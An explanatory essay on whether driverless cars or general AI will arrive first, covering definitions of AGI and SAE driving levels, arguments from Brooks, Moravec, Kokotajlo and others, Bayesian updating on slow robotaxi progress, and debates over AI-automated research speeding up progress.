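# The order in which narrow and general AI arrive, and what it means for labour policy and safety regulation

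## What counts as arriving: the milestones being compared

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about both when its milestones will arrive and in what order. Many expect machines to master particular jobs, such as driving, well before any one system can do most of the work that humans do. Others expect that general system, or something far beyond it, to arrive while most cars still have human drivers. The dispute usually starts with the question of why driverless cars are still rare if general AI is near. Driving is a single task that most adults can learn, and engineers have been trying to automate it since at least the 1980s, so it seems odd that AI could be close to doing nearly everything without having mastered driving first.

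Whether driverless vehicles or general AI comes first depends partly on engineering and economics, and to a good extent on definitions. "General", "driverless" and "arrive" each have several current meanings, and choosing different ones can give either order from the same facts. Below, "driving first" means driverless vehicles become common before general AI exists, and "general first" means they become common only afterwards.

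### What "general" takes in

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as driving a car. Under a practical test from *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a system is narrow if a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it to restore its performance after a small change in the task's context or specification. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a system that can do most work humans do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in most cognitive fields.

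These three milestones do not quite lie on a single scale. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language, and complained that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Breadth may also come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, sorted systems into narrow and general, and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split and proposed five levels, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task.

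Comparing general AI with driving is awkward because it is unclear whether "most work humans do" includes manual work. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, wrote of systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed", which seems to include factory work and driving. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote him and divide general intelligence into ten mental faculties, one of which lists motor movements among its outputs. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) counts sensorimotor control among the things a practical AGI must handle. In the DeepMind framework, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind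 apart from its sensors and actuators, and warns that the resulting measure does not directly predict automation.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear whether AGI must be able to do manual work, a large share of paid work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) contrasts this definition with a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a test based on profit, with no reference to tasks, under which systems would qualify if they could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

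One way to avoid the ambiguity is to define AGI as a drop-in remote worker, a program that can replace a person in any job done through a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, so either general AI or the ability to drive can come first. If general AI has to do physical work too, a machine that qualifies can almost certainly drive, so the ability to drive will come no later than general AI.

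Loose definitions of general AI already lead to incompatible judgments about whether it has arrived. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced on September 7, 2026, that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a machine with the full range of human cognitive ability. The order of arrival is therefore already settled under Huang's usage, with general AI first, but still open under Hassabis's.

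### Driving levels and the people behind the car

"Driverless" has a more exact vocabulary, which comes from an association of engineers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels according to who does what:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all of it, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
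| 1 | The system steers or controls speed; the human does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road and corrects it |
| 3 | The system does the whole driving task; a human must take over when it asks |
| 4 | The system does the whole task and copes with its own failures, within set limits |
| 5 | The system does the same wherever a human driver could manage |

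The "set limits" at Level 4 are the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather the system was designed for. A domain can be very small. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. That vehicle and a taxi service covering a large city are both Level 4, so the existence of a Level 4 system is weak evidence of how much driving machines can do. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the feature is for, not how well it drives, and an observer cannot work it out from watching the car.

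*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) argues that Level 5 driving requires a general AI system, one that understands the overall context well enough to tell a queue of traffic from a procession. Anyone who accepts this and defines "driverless" as Level 5 has ruled out driverless cars arriving before general AI without looking at any evidence.

Remote assistance means staff at a distance who advise or rescue a driverless vehicle that cannot proceed. It exists because of the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining failures. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a person looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to drive on. Under the standard, the car is still doing the whole driving task. Remote driving, in which a distant person steers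 or brakes in real time, does not count as automation.

Whether a car counts as driverless depends on how much human help it needs. *Advice, not control* (2026), by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, says that Waymo's remote agents only answer requests from the car, do not monitor it continuously, and can have their advice refused. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars, which is too few to be driving the fleet. But staffing does not show how often the cars ask for help, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, names the rate of human intervention as the key measure for self-driving cars in the United States. That rate is not public. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in 2026 declined to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.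 Markey is a critic of the industry, and his staff interpret the refusals as a sign that the cars depend on human help, though the companies may have had other reasons to refuse. His staff also cite stronger evidence, a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended because it relied on wrong information from a remote assistant, so the advice decided what the car did in that case.

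### Three dates for one technology

A technology's arrival can be dated in at least three ways. Its capability date is when a system can first do the task to the required standard. Its service date is when the public or firms can first pay to have a system do the task without a human standing by. Its diffusion date is when the technology does a large share of all such work.

Each date depends on a choice of definition. The capability date depends on how reliable a model must be. Researchers often measure ability at computer work by a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% makes the date later, perhaps by years. The service date depends on what "standing by" means. If a remote assistant waiting for a call counts, no robotaxi company has reached the date, because by Markey's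 account every operator relies on such staff. If only a person who supervises or drives a particular car counts, Waymo has reached it in the places it serves. The second definition is more useful because it follows SAE International's distinction between advising and driving, and because it separates a taxi with an employee in the front seat from one without, a difference that matters to anyone who drives for a living. It assumes that the calls are infrequent, which outsiders cannot yet check.

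The gaps between the dates can be long. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, gives the history of self-driving as he met it. In 1987 he sat through a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Only in 2007, with a Pentagon-sponsored race called the DARPA Urban Challenge, did the public begin to think of such cars as practical. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012 and in an ordinary paid Waymo in the summer of 2026, when the service was still tiny beside the number of cars in San Francisco, let alone the country. (It also dropped him somewhere other than his house.)

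Brooks argues that people go wrong by switching between four timescales. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype follows a separate schedule and is a poor guide to the others. A well-engineered product takes about twenty years to reach mass adoption even if it is software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer if it is hardware. Reshaping the economy has taken more than fifty years of deployment. The first timescale leads to the capability date, the third runs from the service date to the diffusion date, and the fourth extends beyond all three dates. The distinctions are sound, but the durations are less certain because Brooks picked the cases they come from. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that there was no reason to think this time was different. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest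 economic effect to transforming the world, and people who expect it to be fast disagree with Brooks. They think capable AI would speed up its own adoption and that old technologies offer no precedent for it.

Mixing the dates is enough to produce a disagreement where none exists about the facts. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, accept every number in this invented table, counted in years from some starting point:

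| | Driverless cars | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 10 | 20 |
| Service date | 12 | 21 |
| Diffusion date | 35 | 40 |

Ann compares the capability dates, 10 for driving and 20 for general AI, and concludes that driving comes first. Ben asks whether driverless cars will be common by the time general AI exists, so he compares 35 with 20 and concludes that general AI comes first. Ben's answer to his question is correct, even though driving comes first in every row.

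The opening puzzle, like Ben's comparison, mixes two kinds of date. "General AI is near" is a claim about a capability date, and "driverless cars are rare" is a claim about a diffusion date that has not come. Both can be true if cars take decades to spread after they can drive. Driving first and general first, as defined above, also compare a capability date for general AI with a diffusion date for driverless cars, because that is what most people who argue about the order have in mind. The comparison is fine as long as everyone knows which dates it uses.

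### A comparison that someone could lose

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who thought general AI might well come first, defined robotaxis and AGI precisely enough for a bet. By his definition, robotaxis arrive when at least a million fairly normal taxi rides a day, excluding rides in special tunnels, take place without a human watching and ready to take over. AGI arrives when a computer program works as a drop-in replacement for a human remote worker and is better than the best humans at every important task a remote worker can do. He credited the wording of the AGI definition to Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster.

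The pair is a good model because it puts a number on "common", says what human help disqualifies a ride, and keeps physical work out of general AI explicitly. It also shows how much the choice of bar can do. The taxi has only to be normal, while the program has to beat the best person alive at everything that matters in remote work, which is close to superintelligence. On the other side, a million rides is a modest amount of driving. Waymo's cars cover about ten miles for each ride they provide, and at that rate a million rides a day would come to under four billion miles a year, against the roughly three trillion that Americans drive. That is about a tenth of one per cent. Kokotajlo picked the figure as a sign that robotaxis had become a regular, profitable business with no catch left in it, so his milestone is a service date with a test of volume attached, and the diffusion date lies far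 beyond it. (Waymo's 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 were about a seventeenth of his threshold.)

Two boundary cases remain unsettled. The first is Waymo's rides: its remote staff do not watch the cars but are ready to help, so a strict judge and a lenient one could disagree on whether the rides count. The second is that work done through a computer can include driving. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to ten miles per hour. A program that could do every remote job could presumably do that one, provided it reacted in time. Burnell and colleagues use the self-driving car as their example of a system that must spot hazards quickly as well as correctly.

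The order matters because it determines who is affected first and how much notice they get. If driving comes first, the early losses fall on taxi and truck drivers, and governments can watch the fleets grow from city to city while there is still time to respond. If a drop-in remote worker comes first, it exposes everyone who works at a computer, across many occupations at once. It is also software and needs no factory, though Brooks would expect firms to be slow to adopt it. The order also affects how much evidence regulators have. Markey's office could put fourteen questions to seven companies, and federal investigators could reconstruct what happened beside a school bus, because the cars were already on the road and making visible mistakes. If a general system arrives before narrow ones have done the same work in public, regulators will have no such record to learn from when they write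 rules for it.

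## The argument that driving must come before general AI

People can drive, and a general AI could do whatever people can do, so it seems to follow that a machine that drives will appear before a machine that does everything. In May 2019 Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, turned this thought into a forecast. His argument has five steps:

1. An AI with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
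2. Driving takes less than general intelligence, so a machine could drive without being able to do everything else.
3. Self-driving cars will therefore come before general AI.
4. Self-driving cars are 30 to 50 years away.
5. General AI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away, and probably much further.

Brooks told a reader that general AI is "strictly a superset" of driving and so must take at least as long. This argument gives the earliest date at which general AI could arrive, not the most likely one.

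The first step alone shows that driving cannot come later than general AI. The claim that driving requires less than general AI implies that it will come earlier, but not how much earlier. Brooks simply believed the gap was large, and called driving "a very low bound".

Thirty to fifty years from 2019 is 2049 to 2069. Those dates conflict with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and with the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected it within five to ten years. They are consistent with the average answer of 2099 from the 18 experts in a book by Martin Ford. Brooks still called those experts "wildly optimistic". That makes sense only if general intelligence is far harder than driving, and the essay gives no argument for that.

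### What Urmson was forecasting

The estimate of 30 to 50 years came from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and by 2019 ran Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Brooks took it from The Ringer's *The Long and Lucrative Mirage of the Driverless Car* (2019), which reported that Urmson expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over that period. The estimate impressed Brooks because Urmson built such cars for a living and was not naturally pessimistic.

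Urmson's other interviews that year suggest that he expected driverless cars to enter service within about five years, and that 30 to 50 years was his estimate for their widespread use, not for the first working car. In The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*, he expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50. In a Slate interview relayed by Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really*, he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and 30 to 50 years "until they're everywhere". He repeated the five-year forecast that December in Sequoia Capital's *MEET Chris* (2019).

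A lower bound on the arrival of general AI must be based on when cars become able to drive themselves, because general AI could exist for decades while old cars wear out. If we use Urmson's estimate of five years instead of his 30 to 50, the argument shows only that general AI would not arrive before the first driverless services, which he expected by about 2024.

A reader made this objection under the essay, and Brooks answered that Urmson meant Level 5, the ability to drive wherever a human could. Brooks had some grounds for this. IEEE Spectrum reported an earlier speech in which Urmson said driverless cars could take up to 30 years and the first commercial versions might work only in certain places, so part of the delay he foresaw was probably technical. But Urmson did not tie the 30 to 50 years to Level 5 in any of these interviews, and he spoke to The Verge of Levels 4 and 5 together.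 Having driverless cars "everywhere" involves both handling harder roads and slowly replacing old cars, and he never said how long each would take. He had also been far too optimistic before. According to The Ringer, he once hoped driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence.

### A general AI that cannot drive

Another reader asked whether a general AI could drive at all, since driving looks more like reflex than reasoning. Brooks replied that a system that cannot do things humans can be taught to do is less general than a human, and so is not AGI. He is right under any definition of AGI that includes physical work.

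The reply does not address the case of an AI drop-in remote worker, which could do all the accounting, programming and research that people do on a computer without being able to drive a car.

Even a general AI that could drive might need too much hardware to run in a car. Companies typically run the largest language models on servers with about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory, while Hardware 4, a computer Tesla installs in its cars, has 16. Power is also a constraint. An earlier Tesla computer drew about 36 watts, which over ten hours of driving uses less than 1% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that drew a hundred times as much would use about two thirds of the battery. The car can't safely rely on a distant data centre to steer it either, because the connection could drop when the car needs to brake. So the first general AI might pass every driving test in a simulator even though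 no car on sale could run it. The capability date for driving would still come no later than the one for general AI, as the first step requires, but driverless cars might not yet be on sale.

### Moravec's paradox

Human effort is a poor guide to what is difficult for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Driving seems much the easier problem because most adults drive and few do research. But reasoning, which people find hard, takes little computation, while seeing and moving, which people do without thinking, take an enormous amount. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Brooks also put the idea forward in the 1980s.

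In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement in the real world.

His explanation was evolution. People do sums slowly because tens of billions of neurons suited to vision and movement have to imitate a simple calculator. Machines have much further to go to match humans at perception and navigation, because there we are what *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) calls "veteran overachievers". In the same essay, Moravec concluded that if computing soon automated most of our informational needs, people would still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport. This is close to the general-first order, and he wrote it 19 years before Brooks's essay.

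In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had lost several bets on the spread of robotaxis, applied Moravec's paradox to driving. He argued, without claiming to be certain, that driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder, because evolution made humans excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly.

If he is right, a general AI that must also do physical work still can't arrive before AI can drive, but the two may arrive at about the same time, because driving could be one of the last skills such a system acquires. A general AI that only does remote work could arrive before AI can drive.

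There are also reasons to think that driving is the easier problem. Jeff Schneider, a roboticist who had led engineering at Uber's self-driving unit, pointed out that a driver gets constant feedback and has to look only a few seconds ahead. A scientist, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a project was worth starting. Alex Kendall of the self-driving company Wayve said that the basic choices in driving are left, right, straight on or stop. A reader quoted both men in a comment under Brooks's essay. But Kendall conceded that making sense of the scene is very hard, as Moravec would have predicted, and Schneider conceded that data on rare events is scarce.

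### Twenty hours behind the wheel

A second argument starts from how fast people learn. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has often remarked that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, while companies with huge stores of driving data have taken years to teach cars to do it. If cars need so much more practice than people, the argument goes, today's AI must lack a basic part of general intelligence, the ability to learn a lot from a little data (sample efficiency).

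The usual reply is that the teenager has had a long head start. Samuel Knoche writes that people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run", meaning that a few lessons adapt a brain already trained on the world. An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much such prior knowledge can matter. They altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, monsters or keys by sight. With the main visual cues about objects hidden, people took more than twenty minutes to finish a game that had taken them under two. A learning program that had never relied on such knowledge was mostly unaffected when the researchers hid similar cues in a smaller version of the game.

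Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the head start does not close the whole gap. Even counting all sixteen years of the teenager's life as training, he finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. A rough check supports him for Tesla. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, or some 330 million hours at 30 miles per hour, which is about 3,600 times as long. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to only about 70 times as long, although it has also trained on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are a crude measure, since a company need not train on all of them.

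Larger models learn more from each example, so perhaps AI needs only to grow to the size of a brain. Patel answers with a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

Error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. A, B and the exponents are constants. When developers divide a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of about 1.8 without raising the error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of eight or nine, which Patel rounds to ten. A tenfold saving is far too small to close a gap of a factor of thousands.

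The formula also shows why a small computer could limit how well a car drives. If N is fixed by what fits in the vehicle, the size term stays the same however many miles the fleet drives, and past some point only better hardware or a better design would help. The constants come from text, though, and may well be different for driving.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has a simpler test, which gives the machine the same head start as a human learner. No known algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds and watching videos, take thirty hours of driving lessons, and then drive like a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, but doubts that this approach would have been so easy. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version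 of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

Byrnes is probably right that something is missing, but that does not mean driving will come before general AI. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers even though they learned inefficiently. Patel expects much the same in office work, where companies can spend huge sums teaching a model common tasks and recover the cost over billions of uses. Poor sample efficiency matters most in work that keeps producing problems unlike the training data. Patel thinks software engineering is such work, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

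### The ball and the snowball

Driving also produces unfamiliar problems, so some people conclude that safe driving needs general intelligence. One of Brooks's readers imagined a 16-year-old on his first solo drive. A football rolls into the road and he brakes, because a child may run after it. In winter a snowball rolls out from children building a snowman, and he drives over it. He knows which object a child would chase, although no driving lesson covered it. Drivers make similar guesses about what a road crew meant when roadworks have left half the old lane markings in place.

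The disagreement is partly about data. The same comment thread quotes Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought Tesla's half a million cars would record enough data to cover every possible case. It also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who thought no realistic amount of data could cover everything a car might encounter. If Chollet is right, a car has to reason about some situations unlike anything in its training.

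Caution can replace some of that understanding. A car that brakes for every round object will avoid hitting the child. But too much caution makes for poor driving and annoys the drivers behind the car. The Ringer described test cars that stalled behind construction sites and braked as jerkily as a learner.

A car can also be safer than typical drivers without handling every strange situation, as another of Brooks's readers pointed out, because a few common mistakes cause most human crashes. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 95 from ordinary lapses such as drinking, speeding or looking at a phone, and 5 from strange situations. A car that avoids nine tenths of the ordinary crashes but has four times as many in strange situations would have about 30 crashes (9.5 plus 20). It would be much safer than human drivers, though it might still be unable to tell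 a football from a snowball. The result would change if strange situations caused most human crashes, or if the car had fifty times as many crashes as humans in those situations.

Brooks therefore faces a dilemma, because neither of two meanings of "self-driving" makes both of his premises secure. If it means Level 5, 30 to 50 years was a plausible forecast, but Level 5 may need general AI, in which case driving is not the easier problem. Dong and colleagues say Level 5 does need general AI, while Brooks told a reader he was not sure. If "self-driving" means beating typical drivers within a service area, driving does take less than general intelligence, but Urmson expected the first such services within about five years.

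### How far slow progress should move a forecast

Slow progress in driving can still be evidence about when general AI will arrive, even if it doesn't set a bound on the date. If general AI is close, today's methods must be powerful, and they would probably have helped cars as well. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the update. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

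Take an invented forecaster who in 2016 gives a 30% chance that a drop-in remote worker will exist by 2036. In 2026 driverless cars still do a tiny share of all driving. She judges that this had a 75% chance of happening if the remote worker will arrive by 2036 and a 90% chance if it will not. The two figures are close because cars take decades to spread in either case, and because driving and desk work draw on partly different abilities. Her new probability is

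(0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.225 / 0.855 ≈ 26%

A second forecaster starts from the same 30% but thinks the two technologies are closely linked:

| | Chance that cars are still rare in 2026, if the remote worker arrives by 2036 | The same chance, if it does not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak link | 75% | 90% | 26% |
| Close link | 30% | 90% | 12.5% |

Slow progress on driving would be proof only if the first column of figures contained a zero, and both the paradox and the small computer in the car rule that out. The weak link between driving and general AI seems more accurate for an AI that works remotely. The link should be stronger for a general AI that must do physical work, because driving is then part of the job. Christiano concluded from his lost bets that he should trust sceptical starting assumptions more, but called the change "pretty small".

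Under the same likelihoods, the forecaster with the weak link would have had to raise her estimate from 30% to about 52% if driverless cars had become common by 2026. Anyone who would not have raised their estimate in that case cannot consistently treat the slow spread of driverless cars as a reason to doubt general AI.

The cause of a delay also matters. In 2019 The Ringer cited a report that General Motors' cars had trouble telling moving objects from stationary ones, and also blamed Congress for failing to pass a law on autonomous vehicles. Trouble with perception is somewhat more likely if general AI is far away, but a stalled bill is about equally likely either way, so it should not change the forecast. For forecasting when AI could do a remote worker's job, how well programs already do office work is better evidence, so delays in driving should affect that forecast less.

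## The argument that general AI could come before driverless cars are common

Kokotajlo's test of a million robotaxi rides a day came from a 2023 essay about whether robotaxis or general AI would arrive first. He suggested that people expect robotaxis first mainly because general AI is the more exciting goal and so sounds harder. He thought general AI had an advantage because its developers could enlarge their networks more easily, its mistakes usually did less harm, and regulators restricted it less. He wrote the argument in an hour and changed his mind about it twice in the discussion that followed.

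### Room to scale

Kokotajlo estimated that about half of past progress in AI came from using more computing power. A laboratory can add power by buying chips and connecting them, and he expected a roughly hundredfold increase within four years. A car, however, has to carry its computer and run it from its own battery. He estimated that a network ten times as large would add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%, and he ruled out a hundredfold increase for at least a decade. He wrote that the network in the car was about the size of an ant's brain, and he suspected that nothing so small could drive as well as a person.

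Counting one of the two chips in an earlier Tesla computer gives the 6% figure. Each chip drew about 36 watts, so ten times the power would add 324 watts. Over ten hours of driving, that is 3.2 kilowatt-hours, or about 6% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. Counting both chips raises the loss to about 12%. But both figures assume that a network ten times as large needs ten times the hardware, and Tesla has since found ways to avoid much of that increase.

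BGR's *Elon Musk Claims Tesla's New Samsung AI Chip Will Be 40x Faster* reports that version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and that Tesla planned ten billion for version 15. Version 15 reached its first customers in November 2026 and runs on Hardware 4 (now called AI4). In UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, Elon Musk gives a smaller figure of three billion parameters for the model that generates the car's actions. Even a threefold increase without a new computer suggests that Kokotajlo's price was far too high.

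The next tenfold increase, from ten billion parameters to a hundred billion, looks much harder. If engineers round each parameter to one byte, a ten-billion-parameter network takes up 10 gigabytes and fits in AI4, which has two chips with 16 gigabytes each. A hundred billion parameters would need 100 gigabytes, about three times the two chips' combined memory. Memory speed is also a limit, because a car that makes ten decisions a second may have to read its whole network from memory ten times a second. Electrek (2026) reported that Musk planned to double the memory to 32 gigabytes a chip, but UA.News says he later settled for 24 because of cost and limited bandwidth.

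Tesla will put its more powerful AI5 chip in its humanoid robots, not its cars. MotorBox's *Tesla AI5, il nuovo chip non arriverà sulle auto* cites a report that Tesla won't have enough of these chips for its cars until 2028, partly because a design partner is prioritising chips for Google's and Microsoft's data centres. This is close to the disadvantage Kokotajlo described.

Musk says AI4 is enough for superhuman driving. If so, the limit on network size hardly matters, since the network only has to be big enough to drive. But the version customers get still requires a human supervisor, so Tesla has yet to show that he is right.

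### Mistakes and permission

A serious mistake by a robotaxi can kill someone. Kokotajlo compared this to training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, under a rule that ended the project after ten defeats. If cars and people bounced off each other unharmed, he thought, robotaxis would probably exist already, and passengers would accept journeys that took 20% longer because of collisions. By contrast, a chatbot can apologise for an oddly worded message, and a program that writes code can correct its own typing errors.

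Developers can reduce this disadvantage by training in simulation, or by letting customers supervise the car and correct it. The comparison also makes general AI look slightly easier than it is. Kokotajlo's AGI has to beat the best humans at every important remote task, including some where a mistake could kill, such as advising a surgeon by video. He accepted that such tasks exist but thought them rare. Even if they are rare, a system that fails at them doesn't meet his definition.

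General AI's third advantage is lighter regulation. A company needs approval to put a million robotaxis on the road, and the authorities have good reason to fear for public safety. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2023 a laboratory could give a general AI control of its own data centre and connect it to the internet without even having to report it. He expected rules for laboratories to come but to stay lighter than those for cars. This advantage matters mainly if one compares the arrival of general AI with the date when companies can sell driverless rides, because permits have little effect on when a car can first drive itself.

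Kokotajlo also raised an objection to his own case. Driving takes a few skills and general AI takes many, so at least one of those is probably harder than anything in driving. Suppose general AI needs 50 skills and each has a 90% chance of being within reach of machines by some date. If the chances were independent, the probability of having all 50 would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. They are far from independent, because a single language model learns many skills from the same training, but the objection is still a good one. Kokotajlo replied that AI would be speeding up AI research before the last few skills were in place, though he said he wasn't confident of this answer.

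### Two changes of mind

Readers soon sent Kokotajlo figures showing that the total distance covered by driverless cars from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was growing about tenfold a year. He calculated that at this rate his million rides a day would arrive in 2025, and said that robotaxis were easier than he had thought. He still thought either technology could come first, since he also gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

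Then Cruise stopped its driverless operations. The New York Times reported that the company had employed 1.5 operations workers per car, who had stepped in to help every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kokotajlo, who had seen only a quotation from the article, wrote that if those numbers were right, his original view had been correct after all.

A chart of total miles could not have shown him how much of the driving depended on staff. The extrapolation also failed, since even Waymo, which kept going, was far short of his threshold in early 2026. But Cruise's collapse is evidence of problems with one company's cars and its pace of expansion, and only weak evidence about how hard driving is to automate.

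### Letting AI do the research

Kokotajlo thought general AI would most likely arrive indirectly, after AI took over AI research. The faster research would then produce general AI, self-driving cars or both. He could find no task in AI research that seemed harder than driving safely, except possibly original insight. He expected whoever controlled the new research capacity to build general AI first, because it was worth more and faced fewer physical and legal obstacles.

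The argument holds only if AI becomes a good researcher before driverless cars have spread by ordinary means. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. The extra research must also speed up progress even without more computers. For this progress to lead to more driverless cars, the resulting systems must produce driving software small enough to run in a vehicle, and somebody must then build the vehicles and get them approved.

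80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states the condition about research speed fairly exactly. It depends on how much the algorithms improve when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays fixed. If the algorithms become at least twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can double the quality again. If they improve by less, each round adds less than the one before and the process fades.

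When the condition holds by a clear margin, each doubling takes less time than the last. Christiano once sketched a case in which AI research doubles its speed after six months and again after another three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so in practice some other limit must stop the acceleration.

In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated how far the process might go before it met such limits. According to 80,000 Hours, his central estimate was three years of AI progress in one year, and he thought ten years' worth was possible. Each year recently, better algorithms have roughly tripled the number of AI models a given set of chips can run. Three years of such gains would multiply the number by 27, so if they came in one year, ten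 million AI workers would become 270 million.

In this scenario, algorithms improve first because programs can rewrite and copy other programs. Chips improve next, at a pace limited by chip factories, and robots come later still. The algorithms could therefore improve while the world still looks much as it does now, with people driving most of the cars.

How long driverless cars would lag behind general AI depends on what counts as common. In February 2026 Waymo's 3,000 cars averaged about 19 rides a day each. At that rate, Kokotajlo's milestone of a million rides a day would need about 52,500 cars, and the world's factories make about 90 million a year. Manufacturing would barely delay the milestone, although fitting sensors to the cars and getting permits might. Replacing most human driving would take a far larger fleet.

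### What could hold the research back

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that this route will come first. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that researchers also need experiments, which take computing power. In AI, the computing power used for experiments has grown unusually fast and software has improved unusually fast, each about three- to fourfold a year, which Erdil and Barnett take as a hint that the experiments matter.

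How much they matter depends on how easily extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and a study of American manufacturing put it at 0.7 for labour and capital. If AI research were like manufacturing in this respect, and thinking and experiments started with equal weight, a standard formula would give

Research output = (½ × E^−0.43 + ½ × R^−0.43)^−2.33

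where E is the computing power available for experiments and R is the effort of researchers, both set to 1 at the start. Now let R grow without limit while E stays at 1. The second term vanishes, and output rises to (½)^−2.33, which is about 5. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would make research only five times as productive.

If each doubling of the algorithms' efficiency also doubles the research needed for the next, that fivefold boost runs out once the algorithms are five times as efficient. That fits Epoch AI's statement that the process would die out before a tenfold improvement, and is well below Davidson's 27. But the formula leaves out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and an elasticity of 1 or more would remove this limit.

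Their other objection is that research jobs involve much more than reasoning. They listed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The rest required work such as handling toxic samples, running equipment and directing long studies. By the time AI can do all this, they argue, it will already have automated a large share of ordinary jobs, so the public would see several waves of disruption before research accelerated.

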